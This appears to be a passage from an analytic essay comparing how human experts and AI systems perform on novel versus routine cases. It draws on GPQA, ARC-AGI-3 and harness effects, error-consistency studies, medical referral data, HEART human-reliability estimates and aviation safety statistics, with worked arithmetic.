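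If we call someone an adaptive expert because she handled a new problem well, the label is circular. It doesn't explain her success or help us choose whom to trust next time. The label is useful only if it rests on something we can check beforehand. For example, an examiner could ask people to explain when a procedure would stop working, then see whether those who answered well also did better after the rules changed.

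### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed a check of this kind for intuitive judgments, which come to mind without deliberate reasoning. Klein had studied how fire commanders and other professionals make good decisions under pressure, while Kahneman was known for experiments on how people's intuitions go wrong. They compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) and found that they mostly agreed.

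In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein regard skilled intuition as recognition, in which a situation reminds the expert of something she already knows. Such intuition is reliable only if the environment provides reliable cues and she has had enough chance to learn them. A burning building is likely to show signs that it is about to collapse, and an experienced commander has seen many fires, so his sense of danger deserves some trust. A trader's feeling about a stock deserves much less, because any public information that could predict the price would already have changed it.

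The same commander may be unreliable in a skyscraper fire where the heat shielding is unexpectedly damaged, because he has never had the chance to learn how such a building behaves.

Kahneman and Klein think most professionals have "fractionated expertise", meaning they are skilled at some parts of their job but not others. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Professionals can therefore be outside their expertise while working within their profession, and a licence won't show which tasks those are.

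According to Kahneman and Klein, experts can't tell a correct intuition from a mistaken one by how it feels, and their confidence often depends on whether the information fits together rather than on how good it is. This would explain why internists stayed confident on cases that nearly all of them got wrong. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend asking how predictable the environment is and how the expert learned about it, instead of how sure the expert feels.

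Sources differ somewhat on whether experts notice the limits of their skill. Klein emphasizes that recognizing an unusual situation is part of genuine expertise. Lecture slides from UC Irvine summarize the other view, that experts too often take knowledge that serves one purpose and apply it to another. The crews who diverted after a fault they couldn't identify fit Klein's description, and Hashem's specialists fit the other view. Both views could be right if experts notice a problem that contradicts their expectations but miss one that resembles something familiar.

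We could ask Kahneman and Klein's questions about an AI system too, but the second is hard to answer. We can usually find out how long a physician has worked in a field, but people outside the company that trained a model rarely know exactly what was in its training data.

### Scientists on questions from other fields

GPQA, a science test, measures how much worse skilled people do outside their field. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts tried to make impossible to answer by searching the web.

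*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which tests language models on GPQA, reports the benchmark's original human results. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field answered 65% of questions correctly, or 74% after a correction for mistakes identified later. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, despite spending over half an hour on average with unrestricted web access.

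The true gap is larger than these scores suggest, because each question has four options and blind guessing would get 25%. If people know the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guess the rest, then

score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

This gives a *k* of 53% for the experts and 12% for the outsiders. People can often eliminate an option without knowing the answer, so the true shares are probably lower.

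The size of the gap depends on how the writers chose the questions. They were trying to find ones that outsiders couldn't answer, so we can't infer from the result how a physicist would do on a typical chemistry question. Still, it shows that intelligence, general scientific training and a search engine can be a poor substitute for knowing the field.

AI companies usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the test came out. OpenAI reported 96% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

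The 96% is not comparable with the experts' 65%, which comes from the full set. The Diamond set includes only questions that both checkers answered correctly, so selection guarantees them a perfect score on it. Selection has the opposite effect on the outsiders, lowering their score. Still, a chemist with a physics question would probably do much better asking Astra than searching the web for half an hour. If no physicist is available, Astra easily meets Mollick's standard for this kind of question.

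The score is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar work. Whoever wrote each question had to know the answer, and a model trained on much of the scientific literature may have encountered most of what is needed. Like a rare disease, a question can be new to a person but familiar to the model, so Astra's score doesn't show that the model can handle a situation nobody has written about. The questions have also been circulating since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on some of them.

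A multiple-choice question also leaves out much of what makes unfamiliar work hard. The question's writer has already identified the problem, chosen the relevant facts and narrowed the answers to four. A researcher in a new area has to do all of this herself, often without knowing whether the problem has a solution. She can also say when a problem is beyond her expertise, but a test that counts only correct answers gives no credit for this.

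The models' poor results on Epoch's real work tasks and METR's judgment tasks suggest that the difference matters.

The bridge experiment is a better template for testing performance under novelty. Researchers could take a task that people and models both do well, change a rule in a way that nobody has published, and compare how both perform before and after. The researchers would know the correct answers, but neither the people nor the models could have learned them in advance.

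### How often people refer the case to someone else

Many people would reply that experts don't need to be good outside their specialty, because they can refer the case to someone who is. An outsider's 34% on GPQA would then be irrelevant, since a chemist with a physics question would ask a physicist. Referral is common. Scott and Campbell (2018) report in *The gaps in specialists’ diagnoses* that about 10% of primary care visits lead to a referral, and that up to half of those referrals involve uncertainty about the diagnosis.

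Primary care physicians ask a specialist for help with a diagnosis in at most about 5% of visits. Scott and Campbell cite an estimate that 10–15% of clinical encounters involve a diagnostic error. These numbers come from different studies and settings, so they are only roughly comparable. But even if every referral prevented an error, the remaining errors would outnumber the referrals by at least two to one.

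Specialists also refer patients, but one study cited by Scott and Campbell suggests that generalists choose the right specialist more often. Scott and Campbell describe specialists who don't recognize a complex case and send the patient on with a "best guess" about which organ is causing the problem. Each new specialist may then overestimate the signs of disease in her own field and order more tests. An audit of 120 letters from specialists answering general practitioners' diagnostic questions found that only 69 gave a specific diagnosis. Some of the others may still have been useful, because ruling out a serious disease helps even when the cause remains unknown.

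The pull that Hashem and colleagues found is a particular problem for referral. A cardiologist will probably send a patient with a strange rash to a dermatologist because the rash is obviously not a heart problem. But if a lung disease looks like heart failure to her, she has no reason to refer the patient. She is therefore most likely to keep the outside cases that resemble her own, where her experience is most misleading.

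A specialist may also be unavailable. Khoong, Nouri and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Diagnostic Recommendations from Individual Physicians versus the Collective Intelligence*, tried to estimate how physicians perform in that situation. They took 35 real requests that primary care clinicians had sent to endocrinologists, gynecologists and neurologists, and posted them on a website where physicians of any specialty could suggest what to do next. They judged the suggestions against steps that two specialists in the relevant field had both recommended.

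Of 105 individual answers, 47 (45%) included at least one of the agreed steps among their main suggestions, and 41% recommended something potentially harmful, such as an unnecessary invasive test. When Khoong and colleagues pooled the answers from several physicians, the share with at least one agreed step rose to 69%. The share with a potentially harmful suggestion also rose, to 54%, though that increase could be due to chance.

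The respondents could include specialists in the relevant field, so true outsiders may do worse than 45%. But the respondents had only a written summary and couldn't examine the patient. The specialists were also an imperfect standard, since the two specialists had no recommendation in common in 17 of the 52 cases that Khoong and colleagues first considered. The researchers dropped those cases.

More than half of the answers in this experiment missed everything the specialists agreed on, which supports the case for referral. But the experiment covers only patients whose clinician had already decided to ask for help, so it can't show how many others needed a specialist and never got one.

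Asking for help more often doesn't always improve care. *Association of Variation in Consultant Use Among Hospitalist Physicians* compared hospital physicians who called in many consultants with colleagues at the same hospital who called in fewer. The first group's patients stayed 4% longer and their physicians' services cost 11% more, but 10.3% of patients in both groups died within 30 days. Many of the extra consultations may have been unnecessary. An AI that escalated every case would be similarly safe but would save no work, so we learn little from how many cases an AI refers unless we also know which ones.

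A physician's score outside her specialty therefore understates how well her patients do, because she can refer some of them. But the argument from referral also depends on her recognizing most of the cases she should refer, which the evidence doesn't support. Software can refer cases too, as Doctronic's does. A fair test would give a physician and an AI the same mix of cases from inside and outside her field, and count the cases each kept and got wrong.

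An AI would have one disadvantage in a comparison with experts working outside their specialty. A cardiologist can refer a patient with a rash because she knows that rashes belong to dermatology, even if she knows nothing else about them. A general-purpose model has no specialty, so it can't tell from the field alone when to hand over a case and would have to judge from the case itself.

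## Whether humans and AI fail on the same cases

A case is novel only relative to what a person or model has learned, and people and language models have learned from very different material. A spinal abscess, for example, may be new to a physician but familiar to a model. This is a problem for the "humans fail too" reply, which relies on a single scale from routine to novel, with people and AI both doing worse towards the novel end.

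AI can also fail on cases that people find easy. Stanford HAI's *Grading on a Curve?* (2020) describes reading systems that could learn from a passage that Father Christmas is also called Santa Claus, but might make a mistake on "Father Christmas, who is not the Easter Bunny, is also known as Santa Claus." Most people would find that sentence odd but not difficult.

*ARC-AGI-3* gives a rough account of what is familiar to today's reasoning models. They do well in a domain if their training covered it thoroughly and answers can be checked exactly. The paper adds that domain knowledge doesn't limit human reasoning in the same way. This seems too generous to people, since skilled outsiders got only about a third of GPQA's questions right. It is safer to say that people and models both depend on what they have learned, which is different for each.

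Tasks that are new to a model can also become familiar quickly. The first ARC-AGI puzzles, from 2019, used coloured grids, which models receive as grids of numbers. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on a later version, the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor its colours. The ARC Prize team concluded that the model had probably been trained on a lot of ARC data. Such puzzles are therefore no longer new to the model, even if they are new to the people it is compared with.

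If humans and AI have trouble with different cases, it is harder to give AI only the routine ones. Suppose a clinic gets 1,000 requests, of which its staff consider 100 unusual, and the model also has trouble with 100. If these are the same requests, the staff can keep them and give the model the rest. If the two groups overlap only by chance, they share about ten requests, and the staff will give the model about 90 that look ordinary to them but that it has trouble with.

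### Shared errors on distorted pictures

Researchers can measure how much the two scales overlap by giving people and models the same cases and comparing which ones they get wrong. Xu and colleagues used existing laboratory data in which people sorted pictures into 16 categories of object, and gave the same pictures to 31 models. The pictures came with 14 kinds of distortion, such as blur, noise and low contrast.

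A statistical model fitted to their scale of human difficulty divided the distortions into four groups:

- a reference group of pictures with little or no distortion
- near out-of-distribution, where people did moderately worse
- far out-of-distribution, where they did much worse
- extreme, where they did no better than guessing

Xu and colleagues excluded the extreme group from the comparison with models because the pattern of someone's errors means little when they are guessing.

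Their main measure is called error consistency. It starts from *p*_obs, the share of pictures that two observers either both get right or both get wrong. Two accurate observers will agree often just by chance, so the measure subtracts the agreement we would expect if their errors were independent. If their accuracies are *p*_A and *p*_B, then

*p*_exp = *p*_A × *p*_B + (1 − *p*_A) × (1 − *p*_B), and

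error consistency = (*p*_obs − *p*_exp) / (1 − *p*_exp).

Suppose a person and a model each get 80 out of 100 pictures right. Their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Their errors could still overlap completely, partly or not at all:

| Pictures both get wrong | Agreement | Error consistency | Person's errors that the model gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 1 | 0 of 20 |
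| 10 | 80% | 0.375 | 10 of 20 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 | 16 of 20 |
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 | 20 of 20 |

The person and the model are equally accurate in every row, so we can't tell which row applies from the fact that an AI matches human accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer, such as calling a blurred cat a dog. They averaged the two measures and divided the result by the average for pairs of people. The ranking of the three families of model depended on how severe the distortion was:

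| Family | Moderate distortion | Severe distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small patches | More human-like than vision transformers | Least human-like |
| Vision transformers, which relate all parts of a picture to each other | Least human-like | About as human-like as vision-language models |
| Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text | More human-like than vision transformers | More human-like than convolutional networks |

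The convolutional networks changed the most. Their error consistency with people fell almost to zero under severe blur or noise. Vision transformers made the least human-like errors under moderate distortion, even though they were usually more accurate than convolutional networks on clear pictures.

No model's errors matched people's errors nearly as closely as people's errors matched each other's. If one person misread a picture, another person was more likely than a model to misread it too. Under moderate distortion, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that the distortion made those pictures look like something else. Under severe distortion, their errors varied more from person to person.

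The models' accuracy also varied more from one kind of distortion to another. The reply is therefore right that people and models both fail on unfamiliar pictures, but they largely fail on different ones.

Xu and colleagues consider human-like errors a reason to trust a model, since people can predict and understand them. But the last column of the first table shows a disadvantage. If a model makes exactly the same errors as its supervisor, she can predict them perfectly when deciding what to delegate, but she will never correct one when checking the finished work. For checking, it is better if the model's errors differ from hers.

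These results are about image classifiers, none of them a recent frontier model, and only four people saw each distortion condition. But researchers could use the same measure to compare physicians with language models, because it requires only knowing which cases in a shared set each got right.

### ARC-AGI-3, a test meant to be new to everyone

The distorted pictures were new to people and models to different degrees. *ARC-AGI-3* aims to use games that nobody has met before. The games contain no words, numbers, recognizable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. To check that two games were different, *ARC-AGI-3* tested whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

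A game can be new to everyone and still be closer to one player's experience than another's. Adults have spent decades handling objects, and the ban on language removes the material language models know best. A quiz in an invented dialect that mixes 50 languages would be just as new, but would probably favour the models.

The claim that humans solve 100% of the games depends on how the developers chose the games. They brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco to try 414 candidate games. (The dataset ARC Prize later released covers 458 participants.) Ten people tried each game for at most 30 minutes, and if fewer than two finished every level, the game went back to its developer for changes. The final set has 135 games.

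Under this rule, humans are bound to solve 100% of the games. Suppose only one person in five can solve a certain game. The chance that at least two out of ten succeed is

1 − 0.8^10 − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8^9 = 62%,

so the game would probably be accepted. momom2, a commenter who read the whole paper, called the comparison with AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the developers had chosen their measures to get the result they wanted. This is too harsh, because the paper states the rule openly, and at least six people solved many of the games. The rule also does what it was meant to do, which is to show that a person can solve each game without training. But to learn how often an ordinary person fails under novelty, we would need the share of attempts that succeeded.

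The AI scores also aren't the share of games solved. For each level, the score is

(actions in the human baseline / actions taken by the AI)²,

and later levels count for more. A person who finished everything but needed twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25%. In a game with five levels, the first is worth only one fifteenth of the total. A model that finished only the first level of every such game, with 3.7 times as many actions as the baseline, would score about 0.5%. That was the best score when the test came out in March 2026, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

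Comparing 100% with 0.5% exaggerates the gap, because the first number measures whether anyone could finish and the second measures how efficiently a model played. The gap was still very large. The test stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, so a model that finished every level would score at least about 4%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, so it must have failed to finish most of them.

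Scores then rose quickly, partly because of changes to the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the standard harness. OpenAI says in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the model's low scores were puzzling because Sol had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. It changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and the software condensed long conversations. With the new settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

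Similar settings raised GPT-6 Astra's score in September from 62.7% to 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW's own reporters, had compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's settings, 34 points higher than with the standard harness at maximum effort.

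The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because the standard harness is the same for all of them. With this harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. According to ARC Prize, Astra invented a shorthand for its notes, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

It is less clear that 62.7% is the right number for comparing Astra with people. The human players had no notepad, but they could remember what they had just been thinking. Letting a model keep its earlier reasoning seems closer to their situation than making it rely on notes. If so, some of the apparent difficulty with novelty came from losing earlier reasoning.

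Astra's score also doesn't prove that the games were new to it. The private games differ from the published ones, but a company could train a model on a very large number of similar games. The test's developers warn about this and believe something like it happened, intentionally or not, with the first two ARC-AGI tests. ARC Prize makes no such claim about Astra, but outsiders can't check what OpenAI trained it on.

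### Predicting wider skill from a short test

A driving test lasts about an hour and leaves out most of what a driver will meet over the next 50 years. The blog post *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test* argues that we trust a new driver because she passed the test and because she is human. People are similar enough that we can learn a lot about how someone drives in general from an hour of good driving. When a driver shows signs of having become less predictable, such as alcohol use or failing eyesight, we restrict what she may do. An AI could pass the same test easily, but we would learn much less about what it does elsewhere.

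The post applies the same argument to software. A few tests are often enough for a program that a person wrote, because reviewers know what mistakes programmers tend to make and can guess where to look. An AI might make stranger mistakes, so its programs need many more tests, or a formal model of what they should do, which can be used to generate tests automatically.

In 2018, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba scored slightly higher than humans on a well-known reading comprehension test. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang at Stanford added one irrelevant but confusing sentence to each passage, AI systems scored lower while people did as well as before, according to Stanford HAI. The systems had learned from passages similar to those in the test, so their scores were weak evidence of how well they read anything else. These systems are long out of date, but the experiment shows why equal scores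 on a test don't imply equal skill outside it.

In a more recent example, from ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without special software and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built around three other games. On another game it scored 0% with and without that harness. We would expect a person who had just played one game almost as efficiently as the human baseline to make at least some progress on the next.

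ARC Prize found that a frontier model that has understood a game's rules usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although it had expected models to need many more actions even when they succeeded. Slow or clumsy play is therefore a less useful warning than it would be with a human, because a model may do very well on one game and fail the next completely. More reasoning didn't always help. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none and 17.5% at low.

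People might still predict models well if they have learned where models tend to fail. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied this directly in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 examples of how people judge a model's wider ability after seeing what it gets right or wrong. The questions came from 79 tasks in two large test collections, MMLU and BIG-Bench.

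People's judgments followed consistent patterns that a computer model could learn to predict, but the language models' successes didn't always follow them. As a result, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially when mistakes mattered more.

A better model can produce worse results on the tasks people give it. In an example with invented numbers, there are 100 tasks. The weak model fails so obviously that people give it only 40 of them, and it gets 38 right, or 95%. People see the strong model answer some very hard questions, assume it can handle easier ones, and give it all 100 tasks, of which it gets 85% right.

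| Points lost per mistake | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 − 2 = 36 | 85 − 15 = 70 |
| 9 | 38 − 18 = 20 | 85 − 135 = −50 |

The strong model is much more useful when mistakes do little damage, but it does more harm than good when they do serious damage, because people can't tell which 15 tasks to keep for themselves.

Deciding whether to let an AI work alone is a choice of this kind. People have used language models a great deal since 2024 and may have become better at predicting their behavior. However, Vafa and colleagues studied answers to individual questions, and an agent working for several hours can go wrong in many more ways.

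Short tests aren't especially reliable for people either. The pilots who had just practised stall recovery did much worse when a stall surprised them, and licensed physicians vary widely in which patients they misdiagnose. We can rely on the driving test partly because we know from long experience how often people who passed it crash. The hour-long test is mostly evidence that a new driver resembles those earlier drivers.

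AI can build up a record of its own. Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles, so we can measure their injury rate directly instead of estimating it from a driving test. But an update may change how the software behaves, which makes the old record less informative. Even a long record is little help in predicting what the driver will do in situations that haven't come up yet, where we depend most on being able to predict it.

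### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Errors are correlated when several decision-makers tend to make them on the same cases. Copies of a single model are an extreme example. Suppose a new disease looks like flu, and each of 1,000 physicians independently has a 20% chance of dismissing it. About 200 will miss it, but the other 800 will notice something unusual and probably warn their colleagues. If copies of one model replace all 1,000 physicians, and the model has a 20% chance of treating the disease as flu, the copies will most likely all get it right, but there is a 20% chance that they all miss it and nobody raises the alarm.

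The expected number of errors is 200 in both cases, but anyone who cares about worst-case reliability would still prefer the physicians. The model's one advantage is that its developer can correct every copy as soon as someone discovers the mistake. But someone has to discover it, and the fix has to work. It is in doubt whether Waymo's fixes for how its cars behave around school buses work.

Real copies of a model won't always agree, because a language model's output is partly random. But as with the Tower of Hanoi, a vote among the copies helps only if the model is usually right.

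Correlation also makes it less useful to have reviewers check each other. Suppose three reviewers look at the same decision and each is wrong on 10% of cases. As a simple model, suppose that on a share *c* of the cases they all rely on the same source or habit, and are right or wrong together. On the rest, their errors are independent. Then

chance that all three are wrong = *c* × 0.1 + (1 − *c*) × 0.1³,

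and a similar calculation gives the chance that most of them are wrong:

| *c* | At least two wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| 0.6 | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

If any one of the three reviewers can stop a bad decision, it gets through only when all three are wrong. Even a fairly low *c* of 0.3 makes this about 30 times as likely as it would be with independent reviewers, so an organization that assumed independence would greatly overestimate the safety of its process. In this model, *c* equals the error consistency between any two reviewers, so researchers could estimate it by giving the reviewers the same cases.

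Models with different names may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses hundreds of models from Hugging Face, a website where people share them. They include at least five versions of Qwen2.5-7B, with accuracies between 41% and 44%. Someone who consulted three of these versions should expect many of the same mistakes because all three are versions of one model. Their similar accuracy doesn't prove that they fail on the same questions, as the picture example showed.

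Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that image models in the same broad family were more alike than models from different families in how well their errors matched people's on each kind of distortion. This is only indirect evidence of shared errors, because two models can match people equally well without failing on the same pictures. It is also unclear whether the resemblance comes from the models' design or training. All six language models that took the altered medical exam did worse when the familiar answer was missing, so even models from different companies can share a weakness.

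People who have had similar training share errors too, as the crew of Air France 447 did. Suppose three internists work separately on one of the harder cases from Meyer's experiment, and each has the average 5.8% chance of solving it. All three will miss it

0.942³ = 84%

of the time. They don't have to influence each other for this to happen, because the case misleads all of them in the same way. A patient in that position needs a physician with different training more than another internist.

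An AI could also play this role. On the distorted pictures, people shared more errors with each other than with any model. If the same is true of physicians and language models, which researchers would have to test, an AI may be a better second reviewer than another physician, even if it is less accurate. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the first physician is wrong on 10% of cases:

| Second reviewer | Error rate | Error consistency with the physician | Both wrong |
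|---|---|---|---|
| Another physician | 10% | 0.6 | 6.4% |
| AI | 10% | 0.2 | 2.8% |
| Less accurate AI | 20% | 0.2 | 4.6% |

The less accurate AI makes twice as many errors as the second physician, but fewer errors get past both reviewers.

However, when the reviewers disagree, someone has to work out which is right. The physician and the less accurate AI would disagree on about 21% of cases, and she would be right in roughly three quarters of those. She might therefore get into the habit of overruling the AI and miss the errors it could have caught. The physicians who gained little from using GPT-4 may have had this problem.

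## What the arithmetic of routine and novel cases shows

If an AI is better than people at routine work and worse at novel work, simple arithmetic can show how common novel work has to be before the AI causes more failures overall. The calculation needs failure rates for both the AI and people. Estimates for people existed long before today's AI, because engineers in hazardous industries needed to know how often people fail.

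### How engineers estimate human error

A human error probability is an engineer's estimate of how often a person fails at a given task under given conditions. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, guidance from an oil and gas industry group, gives two principles behind all such estimates. People have some chance of failing at any task, even in the best achievable conditions, and worse conditions raise that chance.

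A method called HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985, turns these principles into a calculation. An assessor picks the closest of nine general types of task, each with a nominal error rate, and then decides which of 38 adverse conditions apply. The estimate is

probability of error = nominal rate × [(*E*₁ − 1) × *P*₁ + 1] × [(*E*₂ − 1) × *P*₂ + 1] × …

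with one bracket for each condition. *E* is the most that the condition can multiply the error rate by, and *P* is the share of that effect, from 0 to 1, that the assessor thinks applies.

Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, give maximum multipliers of about 17 for unfamiliarity, 11 for time pressure, 1.4 for boredom and 1.2 for ill health. For a task with a nominal error rate of 0.003, or three failures in 1,000 attempts, the method gives these results:

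| Conditions | Calculation | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| Unfamiliarity, half its full effect | 0.003 × 9 | 2.7% |
| Unfamiliarity, full effect | 0.003 × 17 | 5.1% |
| Full unfamiliarity and a fifth of the effect of time pressure | 0.003 × 17 × 3 | 15.3% |
| Full unfamiliarity and full time pressure | 0.003 × 17 × 11 | 56.1% |

Unfamiliarity alone can turn a task that people almost always get right into one they get wrong about one time in 20. The assessor judges the situation's unfamiliarity without looking at how well people did, so the method avoids the circularity of Xu and colleagues' scale for distorted pictures.

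The multiplication works only when errors are fairly rare. High emotional stress has a maximum multiplier of 2 in Bell and Williams's revision, and applying it in full to the last row gives an impossible probability of 112%. Meyer's internists were wrong in about 45% of the easier cases, so they couldn't have been wrong 17 times as often on the harder ones.

### How far to trust these estimates

Bell and Williams checked HEART's multipliers against later research. They assessed about 25,000 papers and kept 180 that had usable error data and at least ten participants per condition. They left 32 of the 38 conditions as they were, revised six, and added distraction and time of day.

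This support is weaker than it sounds. A condition counted as confirmed if later studies supported it or simply found nothing to challenge it. Each multiplier is also a judgment about the worst case the data suggest, and Williams was reviewing his own method. Bell and Williams admit substantial gaps. They think researchers can be confident that the conditions affect performance, and roughly in what order, but less confident about the size of the effects.

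A test on American railways produced inconsistent estimates of human error. Reinach, Fadden and colleagues, in *The Use of HEART to Assess the Risk of Remote Control Locomotive Operations* (2007), asked two experienced workers to assess the same tasks in switching yards, where crews sort and move freight cars. In half of the scenarios an engineer drove the locomotive from on board, and in the other half someone on the ground controlled it remotely. The error probabilities calculated from the two workers' answers were within a factor of ten in only 10 of the 21 scenarios that both assessed. In the worst case, one worker's answers gave a probability of 0.1% and the other's gave 100%.

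The two workers also disagreed about what was familiar. For one scenario, one worker chose the task type "completely familiar" while the other chose "totally unfamiliar". One selected unfamiliarity as an adverse condition in 12 scenarios, and the other in 7. The workers came from yards in different cities, so some situations may have been familiar to only one of them. They may also have had too little training in the method, as Reinach and colleagues suggest. But HEART normally uses a single assessor, and anyone relying on one of these workers wouldn't have known how much the result depended on which worker they chose.

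By convention, specialists accept estimates of this kind if most are within a factor of ten of the true value. With an estimate of 5.1%, the true value could then be anywhere from 0.5% to 51%. An engineer may be able to use such an estimate to decide which part of a plant to redesign, but a hospital can't use it to determine whether an AI that fails on 8% of unfamiliar cases is better or worse than its staff.

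Some researchers object to the whole approach. The review *State of science: evolving perspectives on human error* (2021) concludes that the field must move beyond individual error to the failures of whole systems. An estimate for one pilot, for example, leaves out the chance that a colleague catches the pilot's error.

### NASA's count of what pilots get right

Error probabilities also leave out the accidents that people prevent. By a common estimate, human error plays a part in 70–80% of aviation accidents, which can make it seem obvious that aircraft would be safer without pilots. Uber drew this conclusion in 2016 while planning air taxis, and said operators would want full autonomy as quickly as possible.

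Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA presentation, answered with a thought experiment. Jets made about 244 million departures worldwide between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80% of them, that makes 310. Holbrook set this against an estimate that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights:

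| | No accident | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots managed a malfunction, or human error played a part | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| Neither | 195,199,690 | 78 |

Dividing the first number by the second gives about 157,000 flights with a managed malfunction for every accident involving human error.

Holbrook is right that the 80% figure can't show whether pilots make flying more dangerous. It covers only flights that ended in accidents. If pilots had prevented a million other accidents during those ten years, human error would still have played a part in 80% of the accidents that happened.

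But the phrase "intervened to keep flights safe" makes it easy to misread the 157,000 as a count of aircraft saved. A NASA team uses the phrase in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of ALPA, a pilots' union that campaigns against smaller crews. The figure is the number of times pilots intervened for each accident to which human error contributed.

The 20% comes from *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a report to the FAA by a working group from government and industry. The group used records from trained observers on 9,155 normal flights. On 20% of the flights, the observers noted a malfunction as a threat, meaning something the crew had to deal with. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) says that crews recover seamlessly from most of these malfunctions. Many would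 probably have done little harm even if the crew had dealt with them late or badly.

The same observers noted bad weather as a threat on almost 60% of flights. Using weather in place of malfunctions would raise the ratio to about 470,000. But nobody thinks more than half of all flights would crash if pilots ignored the weather, so the ratio mostly measures how often something needs attention.

To get from managed malfunctions to prevented accidents, we need to know what share of them would otherwise have ended in an accident:

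| Share that would have become accidents | Accidents prevented for each one involving human error |
|---|---|
| All | 157,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 157 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16 |
| 1 in 157,000 | 1 |

Nobody has measured this share. The last row is the break-even point, and the true share is very likely higher, because some malfunctions, such as an engine fire, are dangerous if nobody responds. Pilots also prevent accidents that don't involve malfunctions. The calculation therefore supports the claim that pilots prevent many more accidents than they contribute to, though probably not 157,000 times as many.

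Even a ratio of 157 compares having pilots with having no one in their place, but anyone proposing to remove pilots would replace them with software. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the malfunctions pilots managed would otherwise have become an accident, for a total of about 48,800 accidents over the ten years. Suppose also that the software makes none of the errors behind the 310 accidents and adds none of its own. It would still have to handle more than 99.4% of the dangerous malfunctions to do better than the pilots. Holbrook and Null (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, argue that designers can't build the ability to handle malfunctions into a replacement if they have studied only how people fail.

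### An example with routine and novel cases

The same trade-off applies to other work. In an invented example, an organization handles 10,000 cases a year, 2% of them novel. A human fails on 0.5% of routine cases and 25% of novel ones, while an AI fails on 0.1% of routine cases and 40% of novel ones.

| | Human failures | AI failures |
|---|---|---|
| 9,800 routine cases | 49 | 10 |
| 200 novel cases | 50 | 80 |
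| Total | 99 | 90 |

The AI has fewer failures overall, although it fails on novel cases 60% more often than the human. Someone who wants AI to match the human failure rate on average would delegate the work, but someone who wants it to match the human rate on novel cases wouldn't. A fixed limit of one failure per 1,000 cases would rule out both the AI and the human.

The AI's advantage disappears if novelty is slightly more common. The two are equal when the share of novel cases is

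(0.5% − 0.1%) / [(0.5% − 0.1%) + (40% − 25%)] = 2.6%,

where the first difference is the AI's advantage on routine cases and the second is the human's advantage on novel ones. The failures per 10,000 cases are:

| Share of cases that are novel | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 1% | 75 | 50 |
| 2% | 99 | 90 |
| 5% | 173 | 210 |
| 10% | 295 | 409 |

An organization that tested the AI in a year when 1% of cases were novel would find a third fewer failures than among the staff. If 5% of cases were novel the next year, the same AI, unchanged, would have about a fifth more failures than the staff.

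These totals also give every failure the same weight. If a failure on a novel case does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as one on a routine case, the human does less harm even when only 2% of cases are novel. Failures on novel cases could easily be that much worse, because colleagues may be slower to notice them and may have no standard way to fix them.

The result is just as sensitive to how often people fail on novel cases. HEART's multiplier of 17 would raise the human's failure rate on these cases from 0.5% to 8.5%, giving the human only 66 failures in total, far fewer than the AI. Adding a fifth of the effect of time pressure brings the rate to about 25%, as in the example. Failure rates in the experiments on professionals vary even more, from 10% for the pilots with varied practice to 94% for internists on the harder cases.

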